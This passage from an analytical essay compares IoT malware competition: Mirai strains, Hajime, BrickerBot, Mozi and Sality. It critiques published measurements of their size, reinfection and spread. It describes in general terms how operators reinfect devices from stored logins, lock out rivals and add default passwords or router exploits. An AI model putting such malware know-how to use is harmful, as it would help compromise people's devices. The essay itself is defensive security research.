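The peaks of clusters 6 and 1 differ by only about 5%, which is too little to be meaningful. Bots that lose contact with their server may look it up repeatedly, so a failing botnet can appear to be growing. Until mid-September the original botnet used numerical addresses, which need no lookup, so part of cluster 1's rise that month must reflect the switch to names. Some lookups may not have come from bots. At least 17% of Mirai's domains had expired and been registered again, and the first lookup for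 cluster 2 dates from August 1, almost three months before its first known attack.

The share of the bots in the United States, where the provider's customers were, is also uncertain. Computerworld reports that Level 3 placed 29% of the bots there in October. In Antonakakis and colleagues' telescope count for September 21, the US is not among the top ten countries, and the tenth, Argentina, had 2.2%. The provider's customers were a reasonable sample if Level 3's figure is right, but only a very small part of the contest if the telescope count is right.

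Most of these problems don't undermine the evidence for the change of leader in October. The provider's bias towards US customers was presumably much the same from week to week, so a large fall in cluster 1's lookups alongside a large rise in two others' probably reflects a real change. Rankings of clusters that peaked at different times, or in different countries, are much less reliable.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, White and his partners, Paras Jha and Dalton Norman, were no longer involved with the original variant after Jha posted the code that fall. Prosecutors did not believe the three were behind the October attack that disrupted Twitter and Netflix, according to WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’*. That attack, on Dyn, came from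 cluster 6, so cluster 6 probably had a different owner.

A Mirai botnet whose operator stops running the loader loses a device each time one reboots, and any strain that is still scanning can then infect that device. Clusters 2 and 6 could therefore have overtaken cluster 1 without removing any of its copies. They did inherit code for killing other versions of Mirai, but they could use it only after getting onto a device, and the copy already running there had closed the usual way in. When both strains closed it, most takeovers probably had to wait for a reboot. Cluster 1 seems more likely to have shrunk because its operator abandoned it than because rivals removed it, although the lookup data can't rule out some removals.

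### Did the strains that changed most do best?

Mirai had already changed before the release. In mid-September its developers began using domain names instead of IP addresses for its control servers and made the program delete its own file. They also gave it more passwords to try and had it close more of the ports that bots used to get in. After the release, many different people modified it. By November some operators were compressing or disguising the program to slow down analysts, and one strain briefly generated its server names by formula so that defenders could not block a fixed list.

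The most heavily modified strains did not grow largest, so these improvements did not decide the contest. Cluster 23 added passwords very rapidly but ranked 19th of 33 by lookups. Cluster 6 had the highest peak, and its samples showed no changes over time. Cluster 2, however, changed a lot and did well.

Three clusters are too few to conclude that the program's traits didn't matter. More passwords help only if they open devices that nobody else holds, and cluster 23's may not have. Samples also don't show how many loaders an operator ran or how often he restarted the scanning. Those efforts may have mattered more than the code, since Griffioen later found in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* that Mirai strains would die out unless their operators kept pushing them.

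### The router exploit of November 2016

In late November some strains began infecting devices that password guessing did not reach. Internet providers manage many home routers remotely through a protocol called CWMP. IBM reports that a researcher had disclosed a flaw in one such router, the Eir D1000, a few weeks earlier, and that attackers soon adapted Mirai to exploit it. The telescope recorded the first Mirai scans for CWMP on November 26. Total infections then peaked at about 600,000, at least twice the September level.

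The new infections were in different places from the old ones. Between November 25 and 27, seven of the ten networks with the most infections dropped in the rankings as European providers such as Eircom and TalkTalk moved up. By December 10 the European providers had fallen back, and South America and Southeast Asia again had the most infections.

The strains that used the exploit grew into a niche, increasing their share of all Mirai infections largely by adding routers that the other strains had never held. Nothing suggests that they took many cameras from rivals. The episode also shows a weakness in the lookup data, which came from a US provider and so didn't cover customers of Irish and British providers. Cluster 2 scanned for the router flaw, yet its lookups in that data had peaked on October 21, more than a month before the largest expansion in Mirai's history.

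Antonakakis and colleagues think the best explanation for the collapse is that Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon after the attack. They add that the decline may have been gradual because a router had to reboot before the patch took effect. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* puts the outage in Germany at more than 900,000 customers. But according to IBM, Deutsche Telekom said the attack had largely failed to compromise its routers. If so, patching them prevented infections but could not have removed many. Most of the lost bots must then have been on other networks, where patches, filters and ordinary reboots could all have contributed to the decline.

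The broader decline also varied greatly between networks. Mirai had about 100,000 infections by the end of February 2017. Compared with September 21, Telefónica Colombia had lost 38,589 bots, or 98.5%, Vietnam's VNPT had lost 90.2%, and Brazil's Claro had lost 80.2%. These three networks accounted for about 30% of all the losses. Rivalry between Mirai strains cannot explain these losses, because a device that passes from one strain to another still counts as a Mirai infection. The researchers suspect that some network operators took action against the botnet.

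By then, Jha and Norman had switched to other malware. Between December 2016 and February 2017 they used it to infect more than 100,000 devices, such as home routers, for advertising fraud. Most of those devices were in the United States, so the new botnet does not explain Mirai's losses in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil.

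## Mirai variants fighting over 200,000 devices in 2018

The server lookups of 2016 gave a rough size for each Mirai strain, but they could not show a particular camera passing from one strain to another. In early 2018 Griffioen and Doerr followed individual devices. They published the study in 2020, and Griffioen (2022) reprints it in his doctoral thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence*. By 2018 operators had turned the released code into dozens of strains, with names such as MIORI, JOSHO and MASUTA, and were still competing for the same kinds of device.

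### Dating an infection

For six weeks the researchers ran 7,500 honeypots on home internet connections, in a public cloud and on a company network. Each honeypot connected visitors to one of eight imitation devices, and returning visitors got the same device. The honeypots recorded 300 million login attempts from 203,920 sources, which the study calls hosts. They also revealed the strain, because a Mirai bot sends a test command containing the word "MIRAI" while guessing passwords, and operators who adapted the code put in names of their own.

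A network telescope of about 65,000 addresses recorded how long each infection lasted. When Mirai starts scanning, it picks two random numbers, a port and a "window size", and uses both in every probe until it stops. Probes with the same pair almost certainly come from the same infection, even if the device's address changes. Mirai does not survive a reboot, so a new pair points to a new infection.

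A flaw in how Mirai generates random numbers revealed the exact start time. Its generator produces a sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given starting value, called the seed. The program builds the seed from the time in seconds, two ID numbers that the operating system assigns to running programs, and a count of clock ticks. In theory, these inputs allow 2^94 possible seeds. But if the malware started within the past day, there are only about 2^16 possible start times. The two ID numbers have 2^15 possible combinations, and on many devices the tick count has only two possible values. That leaves about 2^32 seeds, or 4.3 billion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all.

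The researchers looked for seeds that would produce the port and window size they had observed. Several seeds could fit, so they ran each one's sequence forward to check whether it produced an address the bot had probed. The search took about a tenth of a second. The correct seed includes the time the malware started, to the second, according to the device's clock.

The end of an infection is less certain, because the researchers counted a device as cleaned when its probes stopped arriving, which happens after a reboot, a repair or a lost connection. If a router gets a new address when it reboots, its pair of numbers also changes, and nothing links the old infection to the next one. Some reinfected devices will therefore look new, and some that seem to have been repaired will only have changed address.

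In nine months of Mirai data, Griffioen found that reassigned addresses inflated the count of infections by about 20%, but the number of addresses was still only 55% of the true number of infections because many infected devices shared an address. The 203,920 hosts may therefore represent a larger number of devices.

The sample seems fairly complete. Traffic records from a large network operator contained only 2.9% more password-guessing addresses on a given day than the researchers had already seen. In the study, 87% of the sources scanned in Mirai's distinctive way.

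### Who held the devices

The researchers identified 39 strains, of which only ten appeared on more than 2,000 hosts. MIORI appeared on 75,249 hosts, strains still labeled MIRAI on 62,235, and JOSHO on 23,487. These are totals for the whole study, not the number of hosts each had at any one time.

On average, 27,182 devices became infected each day. At that rate, there would have been about 1.1 million infections in six weeks, or between five and six per device. Of the new infections, 88.5% were on devices that malware had exploited before. The researchers describe the contest as largely zero-sum because few vulnerable devices remained undiscovered.

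Most of the devices, about 175,000, carried only one strain throughout the study. The other 28,000, roughly one in seven, passed to another strain at least once. When a device rebooted, the same strain usually reinfected it.

The count of takeovers depends on the strains' own names, which are not entirely reliable. One loading server installed malware under one name and later switched to another, so a device could appear to change strain when its operator had only relabelled the program. AKUMA and XWIFZ shared many of their loaders, which suggests that one group may have run both. The count could also miss takeovers, because a device could pass unnoticed between two operators who both kept the name MIRAI.

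Routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average. The standard deviation was 89 hours, so a few very long infections must have raised the average, and a typical infection was probably shorter.

The malware itself seems to have caused some of the reboots. In one provider's network, MIORI infections lasted 106 minutes on average and MASUTA infections 32 minutes, and 99% of both ended within four hours. Hajime, the peer-to-peer botnet, held devices there about nine times as long as the network's average. A power cut should end infections regardless of strain, and Griffioen suspects that some strains were incompatible with a type of device common in that network. If so, differences in the strains' code affected how well they survived, as selection requires. The comparison is weaker if the strains mostly infected different device models.

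### Returning to a lost device

After a device lost its infection, the next one came 33 hours later on average, but only 1.5 hours later when the same strain returned.

Random scanning alone should not produce that difference. Suppose strain A's bots, on their own, would find a given free device after 10 hours on average, and strain B's after 40. Together they would find it after 8 hours on average, and A would get there first four times out of five. The average wait is 8 hours whichever strain wins, because B can win only if it arrives before A. A larger strain should therefore win more often, but its wins should not come sooner than its rival's.

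The real difference in reinfection time between returning strains and rivals is probably larger than the difference between 1.5 and 33 hours. If the 33-hour average includes returning strains, and they made up more than half of all reinfections, rivals must have taken more than 64 hours on average.

The most likely explanation is that operators kept a record of the devices they had infected. The operator already has the address and password that a bot reported, so when the device stops contacting the control server, the operator can send the loader straight back without having to find the device or guess its password again.

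Other things could contribute to the gap. Some devices may be open mainly to one large strain, which would make its returns both common and quick. Where hundreds of customers share an address, a new infection on a neighbor's device could look like a rapid return. A 22-fold difference is a lot to attribute to these effects, but the study doesn't rule them out. Griffioen states re-entry as fact in the thesis's closing discussion, but the researchers' more cautious position, that observation alone cannot prove it, is better supported.

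A honeypot could test the idea by pretending to reboot and recording the connections that follow. Loaders are easy to recognize because they enter the right password on the first attempt. If a loader arrived before any bot had guessed the password again, its operator must have kept the login.

If operators do return in this way, a strain can hold on to devices for weeks even though its program cannot survive a reboot. The advantage comes from the operator's records, which would help a completely rewritten program just as much. It would disappear if police or a hosting company seized the server that held them. For most strains, a seizure would have been fairly easy because their loading servers stayed active at the same addresses throughout the study.

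### Strains that locked rivals out

A second strain can still get into some devices that Mirai has infected, because Mirai closes only the usual remote login port. Some devices offer remote login on an unusual port, which Mirai also scans for but leaves open.

The researchers found that 8.9% of infected devices carried more than one strain at the same time. MIORI was on 5,680 of these devices, about 8% of all its hosts, and JOSHO was on 3,726, about 16% of all its hosts.

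The 8.9% figure may be somewhat high. The researchers identified co-infections by both strains going silent at the same moment, as they would if one device rebooted, but two cameras in the same house would also go silent together in a power cut. Elsewhere in the thesis, Griffioen treats two simultaneous Mirai infections at one address as evidence of two devices.

Neither MASUTA nor SORA was ever found sharing a device. At the overall rate of sharing, each would have shared more than 400 devices, so chance is unlikely to explain this. The researchers conclude that both strains had fixed Mirai's oversight and were better at removing rivals and keeping them out. Alternatively, the strains may have mostly infected devices without a second way in, or lost devices too quickly for a rival to join them. In one network, MASUTA's infections lasted 32 minutes, which left little time for a rival to arrive.

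Exclusive control of devices did not make MASUTA or SORA large. MASUTA reached 5,338 hosts and SORA 4,631, while MIORI had 75,249 despite sharing thousands of its devices. SORA's count could be a little low because it skipped some networks where researchers might be watching, but not low enough to change the comparison.

A better lockout probably brought little benefit. It helped only on devices that Mirai's ordinary lockout left open, and only until the device rebooted, which the typical router did within hours. After a reboot, a strain that had lost the device gained more from reinfecting it quickly than from having kept rivals out.

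### New passwords and copied ones

A new password could help a strain far more than a better lockout. MASUTA's operator added the factory-set login of an old video recorder, which no other strain in the study was trying. In a single day MASUTA gained 2,645 hosts in Vietnam, growing from 810 to 3,455. That day accounted for about half of all the hosts it infected during the study.

AKUMA tried 17 username and password combinations that no other strain used. One of them gave access to a mobile router popular in Japan, where AKUMA was unusually common. MIORI and MIRAI were widespread in many countries.

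MASUTA and AKUMA each had its own niche, and MASUTA's growth in Vietnam did not necessarily take devices from its rivals. The operators probably found these passwords by looking up the factory settings of different devices.

Rivals could copy a useful password. The researchers recorded when each strain first tried a new login combination and which strains tried it later. All the large strains except MIRAI adopted passwords that others had used first, and they took them only from other large strains. MIORI took a small share of its list from MIRAI and was the first to use most of the rest, while Cult borrowed mainly from JOSHO. The smaller strains MATOS, MM and OBJPRN copied more passwords than they introduced.

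The order in which passwords appeared is good evidence that they spread between strains, but not of how they spread. An operator could have run a honeypot and recorded the passwords that rivals' bots tried, much as the researchers did. Two operators could also have taken the same password from a public list a week apart, and the second would then seem to have copied the first.

In either case, a successful trait could move to another strain without any infection passing it on. If JOSHO's passwords helped Cult, JOSHO's success helps explain why the passwords spread, but Cult's bots did not inherit them from JOSHO's bots. The closest biological comparison is bacteria picking up genes from unrelated neighbors, except that people chose which passwords to take.

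Hosts running MIORI, MIRAI and JOSHO used different password lists in different networks. Griffioen interprets this as operators releasing several versions to suit local devices. Tailoring the lists would help because a bot makes only a limited number of guesses on each visit, so a password that rarely works takes the place of a better one. However, separate operators using the same name could have produced the same pattern, especially for MIRAI, the default name in the released code.

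### How much size helped

Larger strains took over devices sooner after another strain had lost them. Across strains, the correlation between a botnet's size and the time it took was −0.501. The researchers say that size can explain half of the difference between strains, but a quarter is more accurate, because the usual measure is the square of the correlation, 0.25.

A larger botnet gains more devices, but its size doesn't make each bot more effective. If MIORI has ten times as many bots scanning as a rival, it should find about ten times as many of the devices that both can enter, but it should also lose about ten times as many to reboots. If the bots are otherwise equally good, both strains grow at the same rate and their shares stay the same. A newcomer with 100 bots would add fewer devices than a large rival but would have no disadvantage per bot.

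A strain's size would help it gain share only if each bot did better in a large botnet than in a small one. That could happen if large operators had better records of lost devices or could afford more loaders. The study's results suggest something similar within individual networks, where a strain that gained an early majority tended to keep it. But a strain may also have kept its majority because it had the right passwords for that network's routers, in which case its size resulted from its success rather than causing it.

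### Whether the botnets could sustain themselves

Griffioen and Doerr report, as their most surprising finding, that these botnets are not self-sustaining and would die out if operators did not keep pushing new infections. They base this mainly on a basic reproduction number of 1.0033. Taken literally, a number above 1 means that the botnets do sustain themselves, though only just. In later chapters of the thesis, the botnets are described as "barely self-sustaining", which fits the figure better.

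A more serious problem is that 1.0033 is almost certainly not a basic reproduction number, or R₀, which assumes that every vulnerable device is free. If a fraction *i* of them is already infected, the effective number is lower:

effective number = R₀ × (1 − i)

When the infected population is steady, each infection causes one other on average, so the effective reproduction number is 1 and R₀ equals 1/(1 − i), where i is the fraction of vulnerable devices that are infected. R₀ is 2 if half of them are infected and 10 if 90% are. For R₀ to be 1.0033, only about one vulnerable device in 300 could be infected at a time. That is hard to reconcile with a contest in which nearly nine out of ten new infections were on devices that malware had used before.

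The researchers describe the population as steady, with about as many devices cleaned each day as infected. Any steady infection, whether measles in a large city or a botnet, has an effective number near 1. The figure therefore confirms that the population was steady, but it is almost no guide to how well the malware would spread among free devices.

The 1.0033 figure is also too imprecise to show whether the botnets were above or below 1. On average, 27,182 devices were infected and 26,757 cleaned each day, and dividing the first number by the second gives 1.016, not 1.0033. The difference of 425 devices a day is tiny compared with the daily variation, since both counts had standard deviations above 18,000. Over six weeks, each average would have a standard error of nearly 3,000 if the days were independent.

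Even a perfect count of infections could not show how many came from bots and how many from operators. The population could be steady whether bots found all of the newly infected devices, 90% of them, or only half, with operators supplying any others from lists. To show that the botnets depended on pushes from operators, the researchers would have had to identify the source of each new infection.

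There is some evidence that operators sometimes pushed their malware onto new devices themselves. The number of devices held by a strain often jumped suddenly, especially for smaller strains such as Cult, MASUTA and OWARI. Thousands of bots scanning at random should produce steadier growth, so a loader working through a list is a reasonable explanation. But the jumps don't show that the botnets would have died out without these pushes.

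The study's other figures give a rough estimate of R₀ that is well above 1. A new bot's first probe reached the telescope's 65,000 addresses after about 15 minutes on average. If there were 200,000 vulnerable devices, the same bot would reach one about 12 times an hour, or nearly 150 times in the 12 hours that a router infection lasted on average. With the original password list, perhaps one visit in six would succeed, which gives about 25 new infections. The true number of vulnerable devices could be much lower, and a slow loader would also reduce R₀. But even with a tenth as many devices, R₀ would be about 2.5.

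An experiment in 2021 also suggests that R₀ was not close to 1. In *Could you clean up the Internet with a Pit of Tar?*, Griffioen tested a tarpit, a server that poses as a vulnerable device and keeps bots busy so that they have less time to attack real devices. According to the thesis, an average of 13,298 infections were active each day over 35 days, and the tarpit trapped 6,326 of them. Trapped bots went on to guess passwords at 17% of the honeypots they discovered, compared with 84% for other bots.

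These figures imply that the tarpit cut the bots' attacks by almost 40%. With an R₀ of 1.0033, each infection would have caused only about 0.6 new ones. Infections active on a given day lasted about six days on average, so five weeks was long enough for the population to shrink by more than 90%. It did not shrink by anything close to that much, and the average time between infections of the same device rose 21%, from 12.1 to 14.6 hours.

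According to Griffioen, the effect was small because most vulnerable devices were already infected and the bots had more guessing power than they needed. That would mean R₀ was well above 1, but the same chapter cites an R₀ of 1.0033 as a reason to expect tarpits to contain Mirai. Re-entry could also have reduced the effect, because a loader that already has a device's password doesn't depend on bots to find it.

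In one sense the botnets did depend on their operators, because most strains could not infect anything without a loader. This dependence came from how operators built the system, and it would exist whatever the value of R₀. In two strains, the bots installed the malware themselves, so those strains could in principle have continued without their operators.

A shrinking supply of vulnerable devices may explain Mirai's decline after 2016 better than weak spreading does. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, studied 220 internet customers with Mirai infections. Between 58% and 74% of those whom nobody had notified still got rid of the infection. Only 5% of the customers who had cleaned up were reinfected in the next five months. In the 2018 study, too, a large portion of devices never became infected again after losing the malware. The devices that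 strains kept retaking every few hours were probably ones their owners had never fixed.

Enough vulnerable devices remained for the Mirai family to persist. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues tracked Mirai-like infections until May 2020 and still counted Mirai's variants among the dominant IoT malware.

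## Hajime, BrickerBot, Mozi and Sality

Most Mirai strains lost a device whenever it rebooted and then had to reinfect it. Four other programs handled reboots or rivals differently. Hajime closed the usual entry points on each device and kept adding new ways to infect others. BrickerBot destroyed devices so that nobody could use them. Mozi restarted itself after a reboot. Sality, a much older Windows program, attached itself to other programs' files and lasted 23 years.

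### Hajime

Hajime appeared in the fall of 2016 and infects the same kinds of device as Mirai. Its bots install the malware on new devices themselves, without a loader, so it is a worm in the strict sense. The bots find each other through the public directory that BitTorrent file-sharing programs use, and pass new versions of the malware to one another. *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019) found that most bots check for updates at midnight, so the operator could replace the core program on nearly all of them within about a day. A new Hajime bot therefore keeps the traits it inherited from the bot that infected it only until the next update.

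On a new device, Hajime first blocks four ports, including those for remote login and for the router flaw that Mirai strains exploited in November 2016. It then scans for more devices and does nothing else. Up to 2019 it had launched no known attacks, and in a message in its configuration file, its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker who protects systems. That may be true, but a single update could have made the botnet launch attacks.

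Hajime is easier to count than Mirai because each new infection generates its own cryptographic key. Between January 26 and May 31, 2018, Herwig and colleagues collected 10,536,174 keys, or about 84,000 a day. Until late March about 40,000 bots were active at a time, so the population turned over roughly twice a day. The median infection lasted about five hours.

The researchers attribute most of this turnover to reboots followed by reinfection, but their own test did not support this. Earlier work had found that home routers reboot about once a month in developed countries and about once a day in developing ones. Hajime infections should therefore have lasted longest in the United States, but they were generally shorter there than in India or Brazil.

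Hajime grew much larger very quickly when its operator added new exploits. On March 24, 2018, the operator added an exploit for MikroTik routers from a leak of CIA hacking tools. The number of active bots averaged 42,674 in the last hour of that day and 71,026 in the next hour, and it reached 93,467 a day later. On May 8 the operator began exploiting two flaws in Dasan routers that had been publicly disclosed ten days earlier. Hajime peaked at 95,746 bots 31 hours later.

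Neither gain lasted, and on May 31 the average was 42,042, almost exactly the level before the first exploit. Hajime could fill a new niche in a day or two but could not keep it, perhaps because owners patched their routers or other botnets used the same flaws. The study's data are not enough to separate these causes.

Hajime had also followed Mirai into a niche, the routers vulnerable to an exploit that Mirai strains began using in November 2016. Hajime began testing the exploit a month later and used it widely from January 2017. Routers that were immune treated the malicious command as a server name and looked it up, which left a trace at the top level of the domain name system. Of 125 million such traces, 96.6% came from Hajime and 3.3% from Mirai. Because these traces came from failed attempts, they measure effort rather than infections, but they show that the strains that used the exploit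 first did not remain its only users.

Published accounts differ on whether Hajime can survive a reboot. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) states that it cannot. But Herwig and colleagues found that an update on March 26, 2018 added persistence for one type of processor, which accounted for 74.2% of the devices they measured. Infections then began and ended in a daily cycle for a week, until another update on April 2 stopped the cycle. They interpret the cycle as the operator testing the new function. Both accounts could be right if the April update also removed that function, but neither study reports that it did.

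### Whether Hajime descends from Mirai

Böck and colleagues treat Hajime as a descendant of Mirai, built on its source code for guessing passwords. They cite Herwig and colleagues, among other works, to support this. But Herwig and colleagues call Hajime a contemporary of Mirai and report only that early versions emulated many of Mirai's infections, which could be done without copying its code.

The dates leave little time for Hajime to have been copied from Mirai. Mirai's source code came out on September 30, 2016, and Edwards and Profetis of the security company Rapidity Networks dated their analysis of Hajime October 16. In those 16 days, somebody would have had to turn Mirai into a peer-to-peer worm and release it, and researchers would have had to notice it.

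Hajime and Mirai both avoid scanning the networks of the US Postal Service, General Electric, Hewlett Packard and the US Department of Defense. Two programmers are unlikely to have come up with that list independently, but a list is easy to paste into an unrelated program. Hajime is probably best regarded as a separate design that took its password method and its list of forbidden networks from Mirai.

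The case is stronger for Mozi, which Black Lotus Labs described as assembled from the code of BASHLITE, Mirai and IoT Reaper. If Hajime and Mozi never had a common ancestor, the differences between them are not evidence that one lineage split in two.

### BrickerBot

BrickerBot broke into devices by guessing passwords, as Mirai did, and then wiped their storage and cut their connections. Many of the devices needed new firmware or had to be replaced. The security company Radware described BrickerBot in April 2017, after one of its honeypots recorded 1,895 such attempts in four days.

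Its author called himself Janit0r and said he was removing devices that would otherwise join botnets. That April he told the news site Bleeping Computer that he had disabled more than two million devices. When he announced his retirement in December, he put the total at more than ten million.

Researchers could confirm that the program existed and what it did, but not these totals. Radware had counted attempts on a decoy, not destroyed devices. Janit0r also claimed responsibility for two outages in which customers did lose their modems, one at Sierra Tel, a small telephone company in California, and one that affected about 60,000 modems in India, many of them at the state-owned provider BSNL. Together they come to at most about 1% of ten million. The real total may have been far higher than these outages show, but it is almost impossible to measure from outside. A dead camera sends no probes,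 so in network telescope data it looks the same as one that its owner has patched or unplugged.

Destroying devices is a poor way to gain share, because a destroyed device can't infect another. BrickerBot could continue only by attacking from machines it left working. The damage also doesn't necessarily change the balance among its rivals. Suppose strain A holds 60,000 of 100,000 vulnerable devices, strain B holds 20,000 and the rest are free. If BrickerBot destroys half of the devices at random, A keeps 30,000 and B keeps 10,000. A's share of the infected machines is 75% before and after.

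The destruction can still affect which strains survive later. With half as many vulnerable devices, each bot finds new ones half as often, so every strain's basic reproduction number halves. A strain that starts at 4 falls to 2 and survives, while one that starts at 1.5 falls to 0.75 and dies out. BrickerBot could therefore have helped the rival that spread best, without gaining anything itself.

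BrickerBot probably hit mainly uninfected devices rather than a random selection, because Mirai's lockout would have kept it out of the devices Mirai had infected. The uninfected devices would have included those where a reboot had just removed a strain without persistence.

The pool could also refill as people bought new devices. In 2022 and 2023, Böck and colleagues found up to 2,858 Mozi bots and 965 Hajime bots on BSNL's network.

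### Mozi and Hajime side by side

Mozi, which researchers first described in 2019, is a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, cameras and video recorders. It copies itself into a device's startup folders, so it runs again after a reboot without leaving a gap in which a rival could take the device.

Böck and colleagues crawled Mozi and Hajime at the same time from July 2022 to February 2023. They recorded 919,518 addresses for Mozi and 881,616 for Hajime. To avoid counting one device many times, they added up the largest number of bots active at once in each provider's network. By this measure, Mozi averaged 17,125 bots a day and Hajime 14,303. Hajime was about a third of the size Herwig and colleagues had found in 2018.

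The two botnets hardly ever appeared at the same address. Böck and colleagues put the overlap at 0.8% in their summary. In the daily data, which cover addresses that both botnets used within 24 hours, the overlap averaged less than 0.5% and never reached 1%. Nearly all of it was in three networks.

These shared addresses may not represent contested devices, because many customers can use the same public address. The researchers reasoned that the two botnets could not be on one device at once, because both close vulnerable ports. If an address switched from one botnet to the other and back, they assumed two infected devices were behind it. They counted a possible takeover only when the two botnets were never active together and the second appeared within six hours of the first. Of 16,221 shared addresses, 611 met these conditions.

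That is about 2.5 possible takeovers a day, while nearly 22,000 new bot identifiers appeared across the botnets each day. By contrast, about one host in seven changed strains within six weeks in the Mirai contest of 2018.

The researchers think 611 is too high, since a reassigned address can look like a takeover. It could also be too low, for three reasons:

- Six hours is a short window. In 2018 the average device stayed free for 33 hours before its next infection.
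- Hajime's lockout covers only certain ports. Mozi can also enter through FTP, a file-transfer service, and through flaws in web interfaces, so some of the addresses that switched back and forth may have been single devices carrying both strains.
- Takeovers are most likely after a reboot, when many routers also change address, and the test would miss those.

The third problem is the most serious because it could hide many takeovers, but some of the evidence for separation doesn't depend on matching addresses. Four countries (China, Russia, India and Greece) had 93% of Mozi's infections, while Hajime was spread much more widely. The device-scanning service Shodan had data on 11,444 of Hajime's addresses, and 4,631 showed signs of a MikroTik router, which Mozi has no specific exploit for.

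The sizes of the botnets also suggest that Mozi took few devices from Hajime. If the two had been competing for the same devices, Mozi should have grown steadily, because it could take a device from Hajime after a reboot and then keep it through later reboots. About 9,800 new Hajime identifiers appeared each day, most of them probably because of reboots. If Mozi had captured even 1% of those devices, Hajime would have lost about 24,000 bots in eight months, more than it had in total. Instead, Hajime shrank by an average of 11.5 bots a day and Mozi by 1.3. Newly vulnerable devices could have masked some losses, and the argument is weaker if Hajime also survived some reboots, but large hidden losses to Mozi seem unlikely.

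Neither botnet had an active developer by then. Hajime had received no update since 2018, and police had arrested Mozi's operators in June 2021. Both kept infecting devices and stayed nearly the same size for eight months. This is evidence against the claim, made about the Mirai strains of 2018, that such botnets would die out unless operators kept pushing new infections. The claim seems to be false at least for botnets whose bots install the malware themselves.

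Mozi's persistence did not make it much larger than Hajime, and the study can't show how long Mozi kept devices infected. A Mozi bot survives reboots but takes a new identifier after each one, so one long infection looks like several short ones. The median identifier lasted 7.32 hours for Mozi and 5.55 for Hajime, but the mean was 41 hours for Mozi and 97 for Hajime, because Hajime had more very long infections.

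### Why they infected different devices

According to Böck and colleagues, Hajime had ten ways of getting into devices and Mozi had 15. They shared four: password guessing, the router flaw of November 2016 and the two Dasan flaws. The researchers guess that operators avoid each other's exploits to have vulnerable devices to themselves.

Hajime was last updated in 2018, before anyone had described Mozi, so only Mozi's operators could have been avoiding the other botnet's exploits.

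An overlap of four is also not obviously low. If Mozi's operators had picked their 15 methods at random from *M* known methods, including Hajime's ten, the expected number in common would be

15 × 10 / *M* = 150 / *M*

This equals four when *M* is about 38. Attackers in 2019 could probably choose from more than 38 known ways into routers, cameras and recorders. With 100 to choose from, chance alone would give an overlap of 1.5, well below four. Operators prefer exploits that are easy to obtain and work on many devices, which should raise the overlap above chance, though deliberate avoidance could have partly offset this. The count of four is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

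The count is uncertain. Böck and colleagues compiled it from several companies' analyses, any of which may have missed a method. The two Dasan flaws work as a pair, so they represent one choice. Herwig and colleagues found that Hajime had apparently stopped scanning for the November 2016 flaw by July 2017, which would leave passwords and the Dasan flaws as the only shared methods.

Competition could have led the botnets to infect different devices without anyone planning it. An exploit for devices that rivals have already locked brings in few bots, while one for untouched devices brings in thousands, as MASUTA's operator had found with a single password. Operators who keep using the exploits that work will come to target different devices, even if they know nothing about each other.

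Mozi may also have taken over most of the devices that both botnets could enter between 2019 and 2022, leaving Hajime with the ones Mozi could not reach. Ecologists call this problem the "ghost of competition past": two species that don't compete now may have separated because they once did, or may never have competed at all, and a survey of the present can't show which happened. Böck and colleagues give good evidence that the two botnets had separate niches, but very little evidence of how that came about. A crawl of both botnets in 2020 might have settled the question.

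Concentration in a niche also made a botnet vulnerable. On December 7, 2022, Mozi's infections collapsed in a Russian network where it had held as many as 4,671 devices, while Hajime's 20 bots there were unaffected. The researchers suspect that the provider quarantined the infected devices or patched its routers. They estimate that ten internet providers acting together could have removed about four-fifths of Mozi.

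### How Mozi ended

A single update caused most of Mozi's decline. The botnet's activity collapsed in India on August 8, 2023, and in China on August 16. In September the security company ESET found the cause, a command for each bot to download a new version of itself. The new version stopped the original Mozi program, replaced its file, shut down remote login and blocked several ports. It could still survive a reboot, but it no longer spread.

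The update removed Mozi from machines and then locked it out, much as a rival strain would have done. But it arrived through Mozi's own update channel, signed with its operators' private key. ESET therefore suspected either the botnet's creators or the Chinese authorities, acting with the creators' willing or forced cooperation, but could not establish which.

Every Mozi bot inherited code that accepted signed updates, just as every copy of Welchia inherited an end date. Mozi's persistence let it survive reboots but did not protect it from whoever held the signing key.

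### Sality

Sality appeared in 2003, the same year as Blaster. It attaches itself to program files on Windows computers and spreads when those files move by USB drive, shared folder or file-sharing service. It often needs a user to run an infected program, so it is closer to a classic computer virus than to a worm. Since 2008 its bots have also formed peer-to-peer networks, through which the operator can send them other malware.

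Early estimates of Sality's size were much too low. Symantec ran a fake peer for about two days, collected some 12,000 addresses and multiplied by ten to allow for computers hidden behind routers and firewalls, which gave about 100,000. In November 2012, for *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues measured the hidden part directly by placing a decoy in the network and waiting for bots to contact it. On the larger of Sality's two networks, the decoy recorded 912,090 addresses in a day, 41 times as many as a crawler found. Multiplying Symantec's 12,000 addresses by 41 gives almost half a million, although the ratio may have been different in earlier years.

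The second network had 95,809 addresses, bringing the total to about a million. That matches Europol's peak figure of up to one million machines, reported in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Sality was not dominant even then. Four networks of a rival family, ZeroAccess, together had about 1.4 million addresses on the same day, and Conficker, a Windows worm, had reached millions of machines some years earlier.

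Sality was still running when it was disrupted on August 31, 2026, but by either of two reported counts it had lost more than 95% of its peak population. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) puts the number of infected machines at over 15,000. Smith's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* gives a figure of more than 33,000, citing the same post as he read it on September 4. CrowdStrike may have raised its count as more hidden machines contacted its servers.

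According to CrowdStrike, Sality survived because its peer-to-peer network had no central server to seize and because infected files kept producing new infections without any work by the operator. An infected program can sit on a USB drive or in a backup for years and start spreading Sality again when somebody opens it. Reinstalling Windows would not help an owner who then restored the same files.

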